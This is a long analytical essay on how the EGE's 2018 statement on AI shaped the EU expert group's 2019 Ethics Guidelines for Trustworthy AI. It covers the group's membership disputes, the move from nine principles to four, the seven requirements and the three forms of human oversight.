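# From the 2018 EGE statement on AI to the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

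## How the Commission set up the expert group and gave it the EGE statement

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI are a voluntary code for people and organisations that develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence (AI). A group of 52 outside experts wrote them for the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, and published them on 8 April 2019. They contain four ethical principles, seven requirements that follow from the principles, and a list of questions for organisations to check their own systems. Thirteen months earlier, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), a smaller body of ethicists, had published its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), a short document that ends with nine principles. The Commission told the experts to build on it. This official connection is easy to document, but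 it is harder to establish how much the statement influenced the guidelines, because the experts could also draw on other codes and hundreds of public comments, and their mandate differed from what the ethicists had asked for.

### What the EGE asked for

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) is an independent body that has advised the Commission on the ethics of science and technology since 1991. In 2018 it had fifteen members, chaired by Christiane Woopen, and all fifteen adopted the statement. The rapporteur, the member responsible for the text, was Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology at TU Delft. His university's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described the statement as the cornerstone of the guidelines to come. The Commission had not yet endorsed anything in the statement, which carries a notice that it expresses the EGE's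 collective opinion and no official position.

The EGE complained that existing work on AI ethics was a patchwork. Companies, researchers and professional associations had written many of the best-known codes, such as the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, signed mostly by scientists and people from industry. National governments were moving at very different speeds. The EGE feared that developers would shift their work to regions with lower standards, a practice it called “ethics shopping”. It also warned that the debate might neglect the wider interests of society if certain regions, disciplines or industry actors dominated it. Critics later raised much the same concern about the expert group.

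As a remedy, the EGE wanted the EU to launch a broad public deliberation on the values that should govern these technologies, in which people with different expertise and values would be heard. The deliberation was to lead to a common, internationally recognised framework, which the EGE described as ethical and legal in both its summary and its closing sentence. It asked the Commission to investigate which existing legal instruments could deal with the problems and whether Europe needed new ones. As a first step, it offered nine principles derived from the EU Treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights: human dignity; autonomy; responsibility; justice, equity and solidarity; democracy; rule of law and accountability; security, safety, and bodily and mental integrity; data protection and privacy; and sustainability. The EGE hoped that guidelines developed from these principles would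 serve as a basis for global standards and legislation.

### The promise to build on the statement

On 9 March 2018, the day the statement appeared, the Commission's department for digital policy opened applications for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* tasked the group with proposing ethics guidelines that would build on the work of the EGE and the EU Fundamental Rights Agency. The Commission's press release of the same day, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*, more specifically promised guidelines “building on today's statement by EGE”. In the version of the release in WiredGov's *Artificial intelligence*, Carlos Moedas, then commissioner for research, said that the statement laid the groundwork for Europe's answer to the question of what society it wanted to live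 in.

On 25 April 2018, the European Commission repeated its commitment that the guidelines would build on the EGE's work in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the policy paper, or Communication, that set out the EU's strategy for AI (COM(2018) 237). It added that the guidelines would take inspiration from “other similar efforts”. It cited the EGE statement in the footnote about those other efforts, alongside the Asilomar principles, a draft declaration from Montréal and a list by the trade union federation UNI Global Union. It also promised to have the guidelines developed in cooperation with the EGE.

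The Commission made the link officially and repeated it, but never defined what building on the statement would involve. It did not ask the experts to adopt the nine principles or to give reasons for leaving any out. It also had its own list of topics for the guidelines, which in the March call were fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work, democracy and the application of the EU Charter. Democracy, one of the EGE's nine headings, is missing from the corresponding lists in the April Communication and the June announcement of the members. This may mean little, since the word remained in the group's formal task, as the register entry in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) shows.

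### Voluntary guidelines and separate advice on law

The larger difference was that the EGE had asked for a single ethical and legal framework, while the Commission divided the work. The ethics guidelines, addressed to those who build and use AI, would be voluntary. According to a footnote in the Commission's call, nothing the group produced would bind the Commission to any follow-up. The same experts gave their advice on legislation and public spending in a second document, the Policy and Investment Recommendations, published on 26 June 2019 and addressed to EU institutions and national governments. The Commission assigned questions of liability to another expert group, for which it also opened applications on 9 March.

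The Commission responded to the EGE's request for a check on existing law in its April Communication. It wrote that self-regulation could provide a first set of benchmarks, but that public authorities had to ensure that the legal framework respected the Union's values and fundamental rights. It said it would monitor developments and review existing laws “if necessary”, and it promised a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules by mid-2019. This was more cautious than what the EGE had requested, and it allowed work on the ethics guidelines to proceed without waiting for the results of a legal review.

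In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nathalie Smuha defended this arrangement. She had coordinated the expert group at the Commission, though she wrote in her own name. She argued that critics who objected to the Guidelines being non-binding were wrong to blame the expert group, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and its expert groups have no power to make binding rules. She added that in the Recommendations the experts urged the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and prior oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect human lives. Her defence of the group is fair. It also means that the EGE's interest in binding law is reflected more in the Recommendations, the group's second report, than in the Guidelines.

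### Fifty-two members and an open forum

The Commission had planned for up to 30 members. On 14 June 2018 it appointed 52 from nearly 500 applicants, according to its announcement, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The 30 men and 22 women came from universities, business and civil society. Nicola Palladino's *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet* groups them by formal status. Nineteen sat in a personal capacity, and thirty represented organisations, including companies, universities, trade unions and consumer groups. One member represented small digital firms in general, and two came from public bodies, the Fundamental Rights Agency and the European Economic and Social Committee. The call required only the members sitting in a personal capacity to act independently and in the public interest.

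None of the EGE's fifteen members was among the expert group's 52. The EGE consisted of academics who specialise in ethics, whereas the Commission now wanted people who could put principles into practice. According to Smuha, this required engineers, computer scientists and lawyers as well as philosophers, and the companies that would have to apply the result.

On the day it appointed the expert group, the Commission also launched the European AI Alliance, an online forum that anyone could join. The expert group was to steer the forum's discussions and take its members' views into account. The Alliance had a thousand members by the time the expert group first met and more than 3,500 by the summer of 2019. It comes closer than anything else the Commission set up in these months to the public deliberation that the EGE had in mind, although a forum of volunteers mainly attracts people who already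 follow the subject.

### The first meeting

The group first met on 27 June 2018, in a Brussels hotel. Smuha's paper gives the date as 28 June, but the agenda and the minutes both give 27 June. Forty-four members attended and eight sent apologies, including Luciano Floridi, the Oxford philosopher whose AI4People project later influenced the choice of principles.

Commission officials used most of the morning to explain the mandate, the working methods and the deadlines. When asked about the intended audience, they advised that the ethical framework “must not be overambitious or theoretical”, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018). One participant wanted the mandate to reflect the need for a legal framework to protect consumers, developed in parallel with the ethical one. The officials agreed that implementation would have to cover legal protections.

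Van den Hoven spoke next. The agenda, the European Commission's *High Level Expert Group on AI* (2018), lists one slot, from 10:50 to 11:00, for both the presentation of the EGE statement and the introduction to the next session. The minutes record in one sentence that the EGE's rapporteur presented the statement's main points. They mention no questions or discussion.

The members then split into four groups, assigned in advance by the Commission, and spent an hour and a half ranking themes and principles for the guidelines. They worked from notes listing possible priorities and some key questions, and could propose additions. The minutes do not reproduce the list, so it is unclear whether it followed the EGE's nine headings or the Commission's own topics.

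The groups' feedback partly supported the EGE's statement. They wanted a simple, practical text, perhaps with a one-page explanation of how to apply it. They agreed strongly that it should focus on what was new about AI and not restate rights that European law already protected, such as those in the General Data Protection Regulation. This conflicted with the EGE's list, which has a whole principle on data protection and privacy. The experts were closer to the statement on other points. They saw an overall need to keep AI under human control, some worried about military uses, and there was a call for ethical and legal structures to “go hand in hand”. The EGE's wish for a joint framework therefore had some support among the experts, regardless of what the mandate provided.

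Smuha gives the statement a larger role than the minutes suggest. She calls it the group's first theoretical input, and reports that the members discussed it again in later sessions and built on it throughout their work. She also refers to an EGE representative who attended the group's meetings. The two accounts are compatible, since minutes are summaries and Smuha knew the later discussions at first hand. But the statement shared a ten-minute slot with another item, which left little time for its nine principles, and coming first does not prove that it was influential.

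### From draft to adoption

The original timetable was even tighter than the one the experts later complained about. In its March call, the Commission planned for a draft in the summer of 2018, but the group first met at the end of June and could not have produced one in time. The Commission then settled on the end of the year. The experts split into two working groups, one for the ethics guidelines and one for policy and investment, and published the first version of the Guidelines (the Draft) on 18 December 2018. A consultation of about six weeks closed on 1 February 2019 with over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Representatives of the member states gave their views at a meeting on 22 January. The group delivered the revised text to the Commission in March, and it was published on 8 April.

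By then the experts had met nine times in person, in addition to many online exchanges. Smuha concedes that the schedule drew heavy criticism, some of it from members. She notes that nine months was not unusual for a Commission expert group, but this one had two reports to write and was far larger than most. A comparable group on digital change and the labour market also had nine months, but it had only nine members.

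Under the call, the group would adopt its reports by consensus. If it came to a vote, a simple majority would decide, and members who voted against or abstained could attach their reasons. The group did not vote on the Guidelines. Every member signed them, and nobody wrote a dissenting opinion. The members supported the document as a whole but, according to a notice on its first page, did not necessarily agree with every statement in it. Some disagreements lasted to the end. In the last hour of the last meeting, members were still arguing about whether the risks should include artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can.

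### The dispute over the membership

The strongest objections to the group were about its membership. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted 26 representatives of business, 21 academics, three public agencies and six civil society organisations. These figures add up to 56, four more than the Commission appointed, so they are best taken as proportions. Google, IBM, Airbus, BMW and Zalando had seats. Few members were ethicists. The article also reported that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Floridi, whose Oxford laboratory received money from Google and Microsoft, and Andrea Renda, who held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe, both denied that this affected their work. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of interests, saying they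 contained personal data.

Thiébault Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation, told EUobserver that six civil society members were far too few and that the process had not been democratic. His organisation got in only when a subsidiary union gave up its place. Weber also complained that nobody knew the selection criteria. The Commission had in fact published criteria in its call, but they were broad. It promised a “balanced representation” of expertise and interests without setting any proportions, and EUobserver reports that internal documents had at first provided for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also treats the expert group as a channel of industry influence. A Commission spokesperson told EUobserver that the members had a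 range of disciplines and views and were balanced by gender and geography, and that there were few ethicists because the group had not worked on ethics alone.

One civil society organisation, AlgorithmWatch, left the expert group early. It studies automated decision-making and was represented by Lorena Jaume-Palasí. According to a brief addendum on its website, which gives no reason, it has not been a member since October 2018. Jaume-Palasí was by then turning to other work. In the transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *Who is in Charge?* (2018), the moderator introduces her as the founder of AlgorithmWatch who had now started a project called Ethical Tech Society. A change of job would explain the departure as well as a protest would, so the departure should not count as evidence for either side.

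In reply to the critics, Smuha argues that no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the others because the group had to decide by consensus. She adds that on the most controversial points, such as artificial general intelligence, the divisions often did not follow the lines between industry, academia and civil society. The critics' own material offers some support for her view. Weber recalled that the others said no when Google's representative proposed copying a passage from the company's ethics guidelines into the European text.

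Consensus stops any one bloc from writing the text alone, but it also lets a determined bloc keep things out of it. Some members say this happened to the proposal for "red lines". The option of falling back on a majority vote does not change this much, because by EUobserver's count business fell just short of a majority and civil society was far from one.

Palladino studied the group through its members' careers and publications. The group's discussions could not be studied in this way because the Commission released no transcripts. For 40 of the 52 members, Palladino found articles, reports or public statements on AI, from before the group existed where possible, and mapped the ideas they had in common. Their views overlapped considerably. Twenty-eight members had written that AI brings both potential and risks, 25 favoured "human-centric" AI, and 22 invoked human or fundamental rights.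 They really differed only on regulation. People from business warned against heavy-handed rules, while civil society members and some others wanted legislation specific to AI. If the balance of the membership affected the outcome anywhere, it was probably on the question of binding law that the EGE had raised.

The same research shows that many of the experts had worked on other AI principles before they took up the EGE's nine. Members had co-written or signed the Asilomar principles, the AI4People framework and *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long document from the engineers' association IEEE.

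## From nine principles to four

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) put its nine principles under the heading "Ethical principles and democratic prerequisites". The phrase "democratic prerequisites" fits because several of the nine concern how a society should make decisions about AI, and these apply as much to governments as to engineers. The expert group ended up with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision. All four address the people who develop, deploy or use AI. In a third text, which came between the two lists, the AI4People project sorted the EGE's principles and dozens of others under headings that come mostly from medical ethics.

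### What the nine principles require

Much of the EGE's list depends on its argument about the word "autonomous", which it put in quotation marks when applying it to machines. In philosophy, it argued, autonomy is the capacity of persons to set norms for themselves and live by them, which takes self-awareness and the ability to act on reasons and values. No machine has this capacity, however advanced, so the phrase "autonomous system" is something of a misnomer. The EGE concluded that a machine cannot have the standing or dignity of a person, that people must be able to intervene in matters that concern them, and that nobody should manage human beings as one manages objects or data, even where the technology allows it. It also concluded that nobody can shift moral responsibility to a machine.

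The EGE's argument is weakest in its claim that no future machine could be autonomous, because it defined autonomy as a human capacity and gave no separate reason why a machine could never have it. However, its practical conclusion does not depend on this claim, because a legislature can hold people answerable for a system's decisions whatever goes on inside the system.

Under *human dignity*, the EGE wanted limits on how algorithms may classify people, especially without their knowledge. It also wanted legal limits on leading people to believe they are dealing with a human when they are dealing with a machine. *Autonomy* gives people the choice of whether, when and how to delegate decisions. This choice requires systems transparent and predictable enough for people to intervene or switch them off, so the EGE lists transparency as part of autonomy.

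Under *responsibility*, the EGE wrote that AI should serve only the global social and environmental good, as determined by democratic deliberation, and called for a precautionary approach to misuse. *Justice, equity and solidarity* includes detecting and neutralising bias in data as early as possible, equal access to the benefits of AI across and within societies, and new ways of sharing the wealth that automation creates. The EGE also warned that detailed data on individuals puts pressure on mutual assistance, as in social insurance and healthcare. These schemes depend on people sharing risks, and such data would let an insurer distinguish between those risks.

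The next two principles are mainly about institutions. Under *democracy*, public debate should settle the key decisions on regulating AI, and AI must not undermine political decision-making or the variety of ways citizens want to live. *Rule of law and accountability* covers access to courts, redress, and binding law that allocates responsibility clearly. The EGE asked governments and international organisations to clarify who is liable for damage.

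*Security, safety, and bodily and mental integrity* has three parts: safety for users and their surroundings, robustness against failures and hacking, and emotional safety when people interact with machines. The EGE said developers should test all three before release. *Data protection and privacy* requires informed consent to the use of personal data and protects people from surveillance and from technologies that influence their opinions. Under this principle, the EGE also noted an ongoing debate about two new rights, the right to meaningful human contact and the right not to be “profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged”. *Sustainability*, the last of the nine, prioritises protecting the environment for future generations.

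### AI4People sorts the principles

AI4People began in February 2018, with Luciano Floridi as chair of its scientific committee. Its main result, *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls et al., 2018), appeared that November and compared six sets of principles. These were the EGE's principles, the Asilomar principles, the Montréal declaration, the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, five principles from a committee of the UK House of Lords, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups.

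Floridi and colleagues found that the six existing lists of principles overlapped a good deal, and they did not want to add a seventh. Most of what the lists contained was covered by four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed for medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. According to Floridi and colleagues, these principles carry over because bioethics is the field of applied ethics that most closely resembles the ethics of digital technology, as both deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments.

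They admitted that the comparison fails in one respect. In a hospital, it is normally clear who is the doctor and who is the patient. With AI, a small fraction of people design systems that change the lives of nearly everyone else, and the same person may be on either side at different times. They therefore added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). The other four principles depend on it, since nobody can judge whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does.

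Of the EGE's principles, autonomy and justice kept their own headings. Dignity and sustainability went under beneficence, privacy and responsibility under non-maleficence, and accountability under explicability. This changed the meaning of some of them. The EGE treated dignity as a limit that technology must not cross, but under beneficence it becomes a good for technology to promote. Conversely, the EGE's principle of responsibility demanded that AI serve the common good, which is a duty to do good, but Floridi and colleagues cited it only as a warning against harm.

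They concluded that their five principles capture the meaning of every principle in the six documents, but they did not show this for the EGE's list. Their comparison leaves out its principle of democracy, and under "rule of law and accountability" they discussed accountability but not the rule of law.

The two counts of principles also differ by two, which does not affect the argument. Floridi and colleagues counted 47 principles in six documents, nine of them the EGE's. In the Draft, the experts named the same six documents but wrote that AI4People had surveyed the EGE's nine principles and 36 others, which makes 45.

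### The Draft takes over all five

Four of the article's thirteen authors were members of the expert group: Floridi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi. The article came out on 26 November 2018, and the Draft followed about three weeks later with the same five principles. The experts credited AI4People with proposing and justifying the principles, and argued that convergence allowed them to recognise most of the principles earlier groups had put forward while clarifying the aims those principles served.

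The experts wrote their own text under the five headings, and it was often more specific than the article. Beneficence ranged from “wealth maximization” to the protection of democracy and the UN Sustainable Development Goals. Non-maleficence covered physical, psychological, financial and social harm, and possibly harm to animals and the environment. Under autonomy, the experts gave users a right to know when they are interacting with AI, to decide whether to be subject to its decisions, to opt out and to withdraw. Justice included redress and high standards of accountability. Explicability extended to business models, so that people would know the intentions of a system's developers.

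Unlike AI4People's scheme, the Draft also based its principles on five families of fundamental rights from the EU Treaties and the EU Charter: dignity; individual freedom; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights. In the experts' example, every human being has inherent worth, so people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. Informed consent is one way of putting that principle into practice. Several of the EGE's headings that had disappeared from the list of principles thus reappeared among the rights.

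### Beneficence goes and four remain

The final Guidelines have four principles because the group dropped beneficence. Smuha names it as one of the most controversial points in the discussions, but does not report the arguments on either side. One difficulty is that a duty to do good would call into question many products that are merely harmless or entertaining, whereas a duty to avoid harm can apply to every system. The Draft's version of the principle also mixed economic growth with social justice in a way that almost any member could have objected to.

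Beneficence remains only as a statement, just before the list, that AI systems should improve individual and collective wellbeing. This statement is shortened from the opening line of the old principle and is not one of the four "ethical imperatives" that follow. The cut also affected the EGE's principle of responsibility, whose positive half, the duty to serve the common good, fit most naturally under beneficence.

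According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The four principles spell out what "ethical" means and are listed in the order the corresponding rights appear in the EU Charter.

*Respect for human autonomy* means that people keep full and effective self-determination when they deal with AI and can take part in the democratic process. AI systems should not unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate them, and humans should oversee how the systems work. The final text drops the Draft's list of users' rights from this principle. It also moves closer to the EGE's terminology by renaming the requirement "Governance of AI Autonomy", which the EGE would have considered a misnomer, to "human agency and oversight".

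*Prevention of harm* protects dignity and mental and physical integrity, and requires systems to be secure and technically robust. The experts asked for particular attention to vulnerable people and to unequal relationships, such as those between employers and employees. The principle also covers the natural environment and all living beings.

*Fairness* has a substantive and a procedural side. The substantive side requires a just distribution of benefits and burdens, equal opportunity, and freedom from unfair bias. It also requires practitioners to keep their means in proportion to their ends. The procedural side requires that people can contest a decision and obtain redress, so they must be able to identify who is accountable for it. A bank's lending system that treats all groups alike but gives rejected applicants no way to appeal might satisfy the substantive side but would fail the procedural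 one.

*Explicability* supports that procedural side, because people can hardly contest a decision without knowing how it was made. The experts conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In those cases, other measures may have to suffice, such as records that let an auditor trace what the system did. People are owed more explanation when more is at stake, so a parole decision calls for far more than a shopping recommendation.

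The experts also changed how they credited their sources. In the final text, AI4People appears only in a footnote, while the EGE remains in the main text as the work on which the group builds. The sentence crediting the EGE, about recognising most earlier principles and clarifying their ends, is reworked from the one that justified AI4People's synthesis in the Draft, so it is weak evidence of a change in substance. Another footnote links the principles to articles of the EU Charter and pairs explicability with "Responsibility". Neither published version lists responsibility as a principle, so the word may be left over from an internal version.

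### Where each principle went

The following table shows where each EGE principle mainly appears in the Guidelines but omits many passing mentions. It is based on a comparison of the texts and has no official standing.

| EGE principle | Heading in AI4People | Main place in the Guidelines | What has no clear successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Beneficence | Fundamental rights; also prevention of harm | Its place as a principle of its own |
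| Autonomy | Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy | The argument that only humans can be autonomous |
| Responsibility | Non-maleficence | Divided between prevention of harm, the sentence on wellbeing and the accountability requirement | Democratic deliberation on what counts as the common good |
| Justice, equity and solidarity | Justice | Fairness; solidarity among the fundamental rights | Global justice and new models of benefit sharing |
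| Democracy | None | Fundamental rights; a clause under autonomy | Public debate as the source of key decisions on regulation |
| Rule of law and accountability | Explicability (accountability only) | Rule of law among the fundamental rights; accountability among the requirements; redress under fairness | The call for binding law, which the group took up in its separate policy recommendations |
| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity | Non-maleficence (security in general) | Prevention of harm; a requirement on robustness and safety | Emotional safety as a separate category |
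| Data protection and privacy | Non-maleficence | A requirement on privacy and data governance | The two new rights |
| Sustainability | Beneficence | A requirement on societal and environmental wellbeing; also prevention of harm | The priority of environmental protection in policy |

The Guidelines contain neither of the two new rights, though traces of both remain. Under dignity, the experts wrote that people are not objects to be sorted, scored or manipulated, which recalls the right not to be profiled or nudged. But a right not to be nudged would rule out a good deal of ordinary advertising and app design. The experts also asked for the option of dealing with a human instead of a machine where fundamental rights require it, whereas a general right to human contact would apply even where no other right is at stake.

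### Condensed or replaced

On one reading, the four principles condense the nine. The table largely supports this, since most of what the EGE asked of an AI system appears somewhere in the Guidelines. Moving dignity from the principles to the rights on which they rest arguably raised its status. The EGE's list had also put a foundation of all human rights next to a rule on data collection, and the experts had good reason to separate these levels.

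Condensing the nine principles, however, does not by itself produce these four. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) mapped AI guidelines from around the world and found them converging on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. The EGE's list has headings for responsibility and privacy, but the Guidelines do not include either among their principles. Two of the four medical principles, beneficence and autonomy, are missing from the five. Effy Vayena also co-wrote the AI4People article. Christen (2020) reports eleven clusters of values from a review of 84 guidelines, with separate clusters for dignity, solidarity, sustainability and privacy. Such surveys record which values documents share, and a shared value need not be a fundamental one. They do show that someone sorting similar material without the medical headings could easily arrive at a different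 list.

The other reading is that the experts replaced a civic framework with a medical one. The EGE wanted citizens to deliberate on what AI should be for. Medical ethics can largely assume its purpose, the patient's health, and concentrates on how professionals should treat the people in their care. That focus suits a code for practitioners, who can make a system safer but cannot hold a public debate for a whole society. It also helps explain why democracy was the only EGE principle without a heading in AI4People.

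This second reading fits the Draft's list of principles well but the final text less well. AI4People states on its website that the expert group adopted its result in 2019. By then the group had removed one of the five principles, renamed most of the others and tied them all to the EU Charter. Three of the remaining four are still recognisably the principles of medical ethics, and the fourth is AI4People's own addition. The headings therefore come from AI4People, while much of the content under them agrees with the EGE. The main loss is that the final text no longer presents democracy as the way to decide what AI is for, only as something that AI must not damage.

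### When principles conflict

The EGE did not rank its principles. It asked how conflicting values should be weighed in design, “and by whom”, and complained that debates about self-driving cars concentrated instead on whom to save in an unavoidable crash. The experts gave little help in the Draft. They wrote that there was “no set way” to deal with trade-offs, and suggested going back to the underlying rights and involving an ethics expert. Commenters in the consultation asked for more, which, according to Smuha, led the group to add guidance on trade-offs.

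The final text uses predictive policing as its example, meaning software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who may commit them. The software may prevent harm by reducing crime, but it can involve surveillance that restricts people's liberty and privacy. The experts offered no formula for such cases, but they wanted practitioners to reason from evidence instead of intuition, and they wanted the overall benefits to substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals. They also called for accountable methods of deliberation, in line with Europe's commitment to democratic participation. This deliberation is close to what the EGE had in mind, although the experts did not specify who should take part or whether a police force would have to follow the outcome.

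The experts held that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be weighed against other principles. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, an organisation should not go ahead with the system in that form. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that industry members had unalterable principles deleted from the text, but it still contains this general one.

The rule's effect depends on what counts as a violation of dignity, and the Guidelines contain no test for that. If ranking citizens by their predicted criminality treats them as objects, the police may not do it at all, but if it only intrudes on their privacy, they may do it whenever the benefits are large enough. Both descriptions are plausible, and an organisation that wants to use such a system will prefer the second. *Algorithmic accountability*, by the digital rights organisation Access Now,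 raised a related concern about the Guidelines' reliance on ethics, arguing that people can write off the violation of an ethical principle as collateral damage, whereas human rights must be respected in all circumstances. The rule on dignity partly meets this objection, but in a voluntary code the organisation that builds or uses the system also decides whether the rule applies to it.

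## The seven requirements and the critical concerns

The four principles are aims, such as preventing harm, and a software team cannot tell from them what to build or how to test it. The seven requirements in Chapter II of the Guidelines partly fill this gap by describing conditions that people can work towards and check. For example, technical robustness, which serves the prevention of harm, includes a fallback plan that developers can build and test. When a problem occurs, the system switches from a statistical method to fixed rules, or asks a human operator before it continues.

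The experts also set out who has to do what. Developers apply the requirements when they design and build a system. Deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work or offer it to others, make sure the system meets the requirements. End-users and the wider public should know about the requirements and be able to ask for them. These duties last for the system's whole life cycle. The EGE had asked for strict safety tests before release, but a system that learns from new data can change after release. In the Draft, the experts therefore wanted testing to continue, “especially after deployment”.

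### From ten requirements to seven

In the Draft, which the European Commission published in December 2018, the experts listed ten requirements in alphabetical order to stress that all were equally important. They later merged eight of these into four, kept two separate and added one. The final text, which the Commission released on 8 April 2019, has the following seven.

| Requirement | Sub-headings | Requirements in the Draft | Linked principle |
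|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights; human agency; human oversight | Governance of AI autonomy; respect for human autonomy | Respect for human autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack and security; fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; reliability and reproducibility | Robustness; safety | Prevention of harm |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy; quality and integrity of data; access to data | Respect for privacy; data governance | Prevention of harm |
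| Transparency | Traceability; explainability; communication | Transparency | Explicability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias; accessibility and universal design; stakeholder participation | Non-discrimination; design for all | Fairness |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Sustainability; social impact; society and democracy | None | Fairness and prevention of harm |
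| Accountability | Auditability; minimisation and reporting of negative impacts; trade-offs; redress | Accountability | Fairness |

Some of the mergers tidied up an overlap. Robustness and safety, for instance, had both dealt with errors in operation.

*Human agency and oversight* takes up the EGE's principle of autonomy. If a system could damage fundamental rights, the organisation should assess the impact before development starts. People should have the knowledge and tools to understand and challenge a system, and software alone should not make decisions that significantly affect them.

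The requirement of *technical robustness and safety* includes the EGE's demands for safety and protection against hacking. It also includes two engineering standards that the EGE had not mentioned, accuracy and reproducibility. If a system cannot avoid occasional mistakes, it should at least indicate how likely they are. Reproducibility means that independent evaluators can repeat a test and get the same result. In the Draft, the experts warned that a lack of reproducibility could lead to unintended discrimination.

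The EGE treated data protection mainly as a matter of consent and freedom from surveillance. The requirement of *privacy and data governance* adds data quality and rules on who may access the data. The Draft illustrates why quality matters with the example of pictures of the same person ending up in both the training data and the test data. The developers are then testing the system partly on faces it was trained on, so its measured performance will be too high.

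*Transparency*, which the EGE statement had treated as part of autonomy, became a separate requirement with three parts. Traceability means keeping records of the data and the steps behind a decision. People cannot always tell from these records why a system reached a result, but they can see how the result came about, which helps them find errors and prevent new ones. Explainability concerns the reasons for a result, and the experts accepted that improving it may reduce accuracy. Communication covers what an organisation tells people about a system, including its abilities and limits and the fact that it is a machine.

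The EGE's principle of justice reappears in a narrower form under *diversity, non-discrimination and fairness*. The experts kept the call to remove bias early and added that products should be usable by people of all ages and abilities, and that organisations should consult the people a system may affect. The EGE's aim of fair access across and within societies was much broader than making products accessible.

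The heading *Societal and environmental wellbeing* was new, but the experts had already mentioned the environment in the Draft, under two of the principles and under safety. The requirement gives the EGE's principle of sustainability a practical form. Under it, organisations should examine, for example, how much energy they use to train a system, and look at the supply chain as well. The sub-heading on social impact deals with machines that imitate human company and may change how people relate to each other, which comes close to the EGE's concern for emotional safety. Under “society and democracy”, the experts asked for careful consideration of AI in politics and elections. A development team will find this requirement the hardest to check, because it can measure electricity use but has no comparable way to measure an effect on democracy.

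*Accountability* draws on two of the EGE's principles, responsibility and the rule of law. The experts explained in the Draft that the remedy should fit the harm. If a system misreads a medical claim and refuses to reimburse it, money may be enough, but a victim of discrimination may need an explanation and an apology at least as much as money. The final text adds independent audits for systems that affect fundamental rights, and protection for whistle-blowers, trade unions and others who report problems. The EGE had also wanted governments to settle who is liable for damage, which companies cannot do by following a code.

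### Three forms of human oversight

The EGE took the phrase “meaningful human control” from the debate on weapons and credited it to the campaign group Article 36. It reported that most of the states in the United Nations talks on conventional weapons had endorsed the idea. It saw a broad consensus, for self-driving cars as well as weapons, that people can be morally responsible for what a system does only if they, and not the algorithms, ultimately control it. The EGE did not define the term, and wrote that the debate now had to turn to what it means and how to put it into practice.

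It also raised a difficulty that any definition must address. An organisation might place a person next to a machine as a “moral crumple zone”, who would take the blame for an error without having had a real chance to prevent it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The Draft covers human oversight under "Governance of AI Autonomy". The more autonomy a system has, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, and the greater its effect on society, the more or the earlier people should intervene. Users, particularly at work, should be free to depart from what the system recommends. A footnote divides AI into five levels of autonomy, from programs with fixed responses to machines that would have to understand the rules and conventions of their surroundings. The experts assigned responsibility to the developer at the two lowest levels and did not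 assign it to anyone at the other three. The EGE, which held that nobody can shift responsibility to a machine, would have objected to leaving it unassigned for the more autonomous systems.

The final text no longer contains the scale. The experts instead defined three forms of oversight:

- *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. If software suggests who should receive a welfare benefit and a caseworker approves or rejects each suggestion, the caseworker is in the loop.
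- *Human-on-the-loop* means that people can intervene during the design of the system and then monitor it at work. A bank might limit what a trading program may buy, and have staff watch the trades and stop the program if it misbehaves.
- *Human-in-command* means that people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it, if at all. A hospital board does this when it allows a diagnostic tool for adults but not for children, on whom nobody has tested it.

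According to the experts, human intervention in every decision is in many cases “neither possible nor desirable”. The EGE's own examples of AI, which include software that trades shares within milliseconds and cars that brake by themselves to prevent a collision, support this view. The trading software would lose its purpose if a person had to approve every trade, and a driver who had to approve the braking would do so too late.

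The experts also changed the Draft's rule that the more autonomy a machine has, the stricter its testing and governance must be. In the final text, strictness depends instead on how little oversight a human can exercise. The practical result is much the same, but the new wording starts from the human being, as the EGE had wanted. The experts also added that public authorities must be able to exercise oversight within their mandates.

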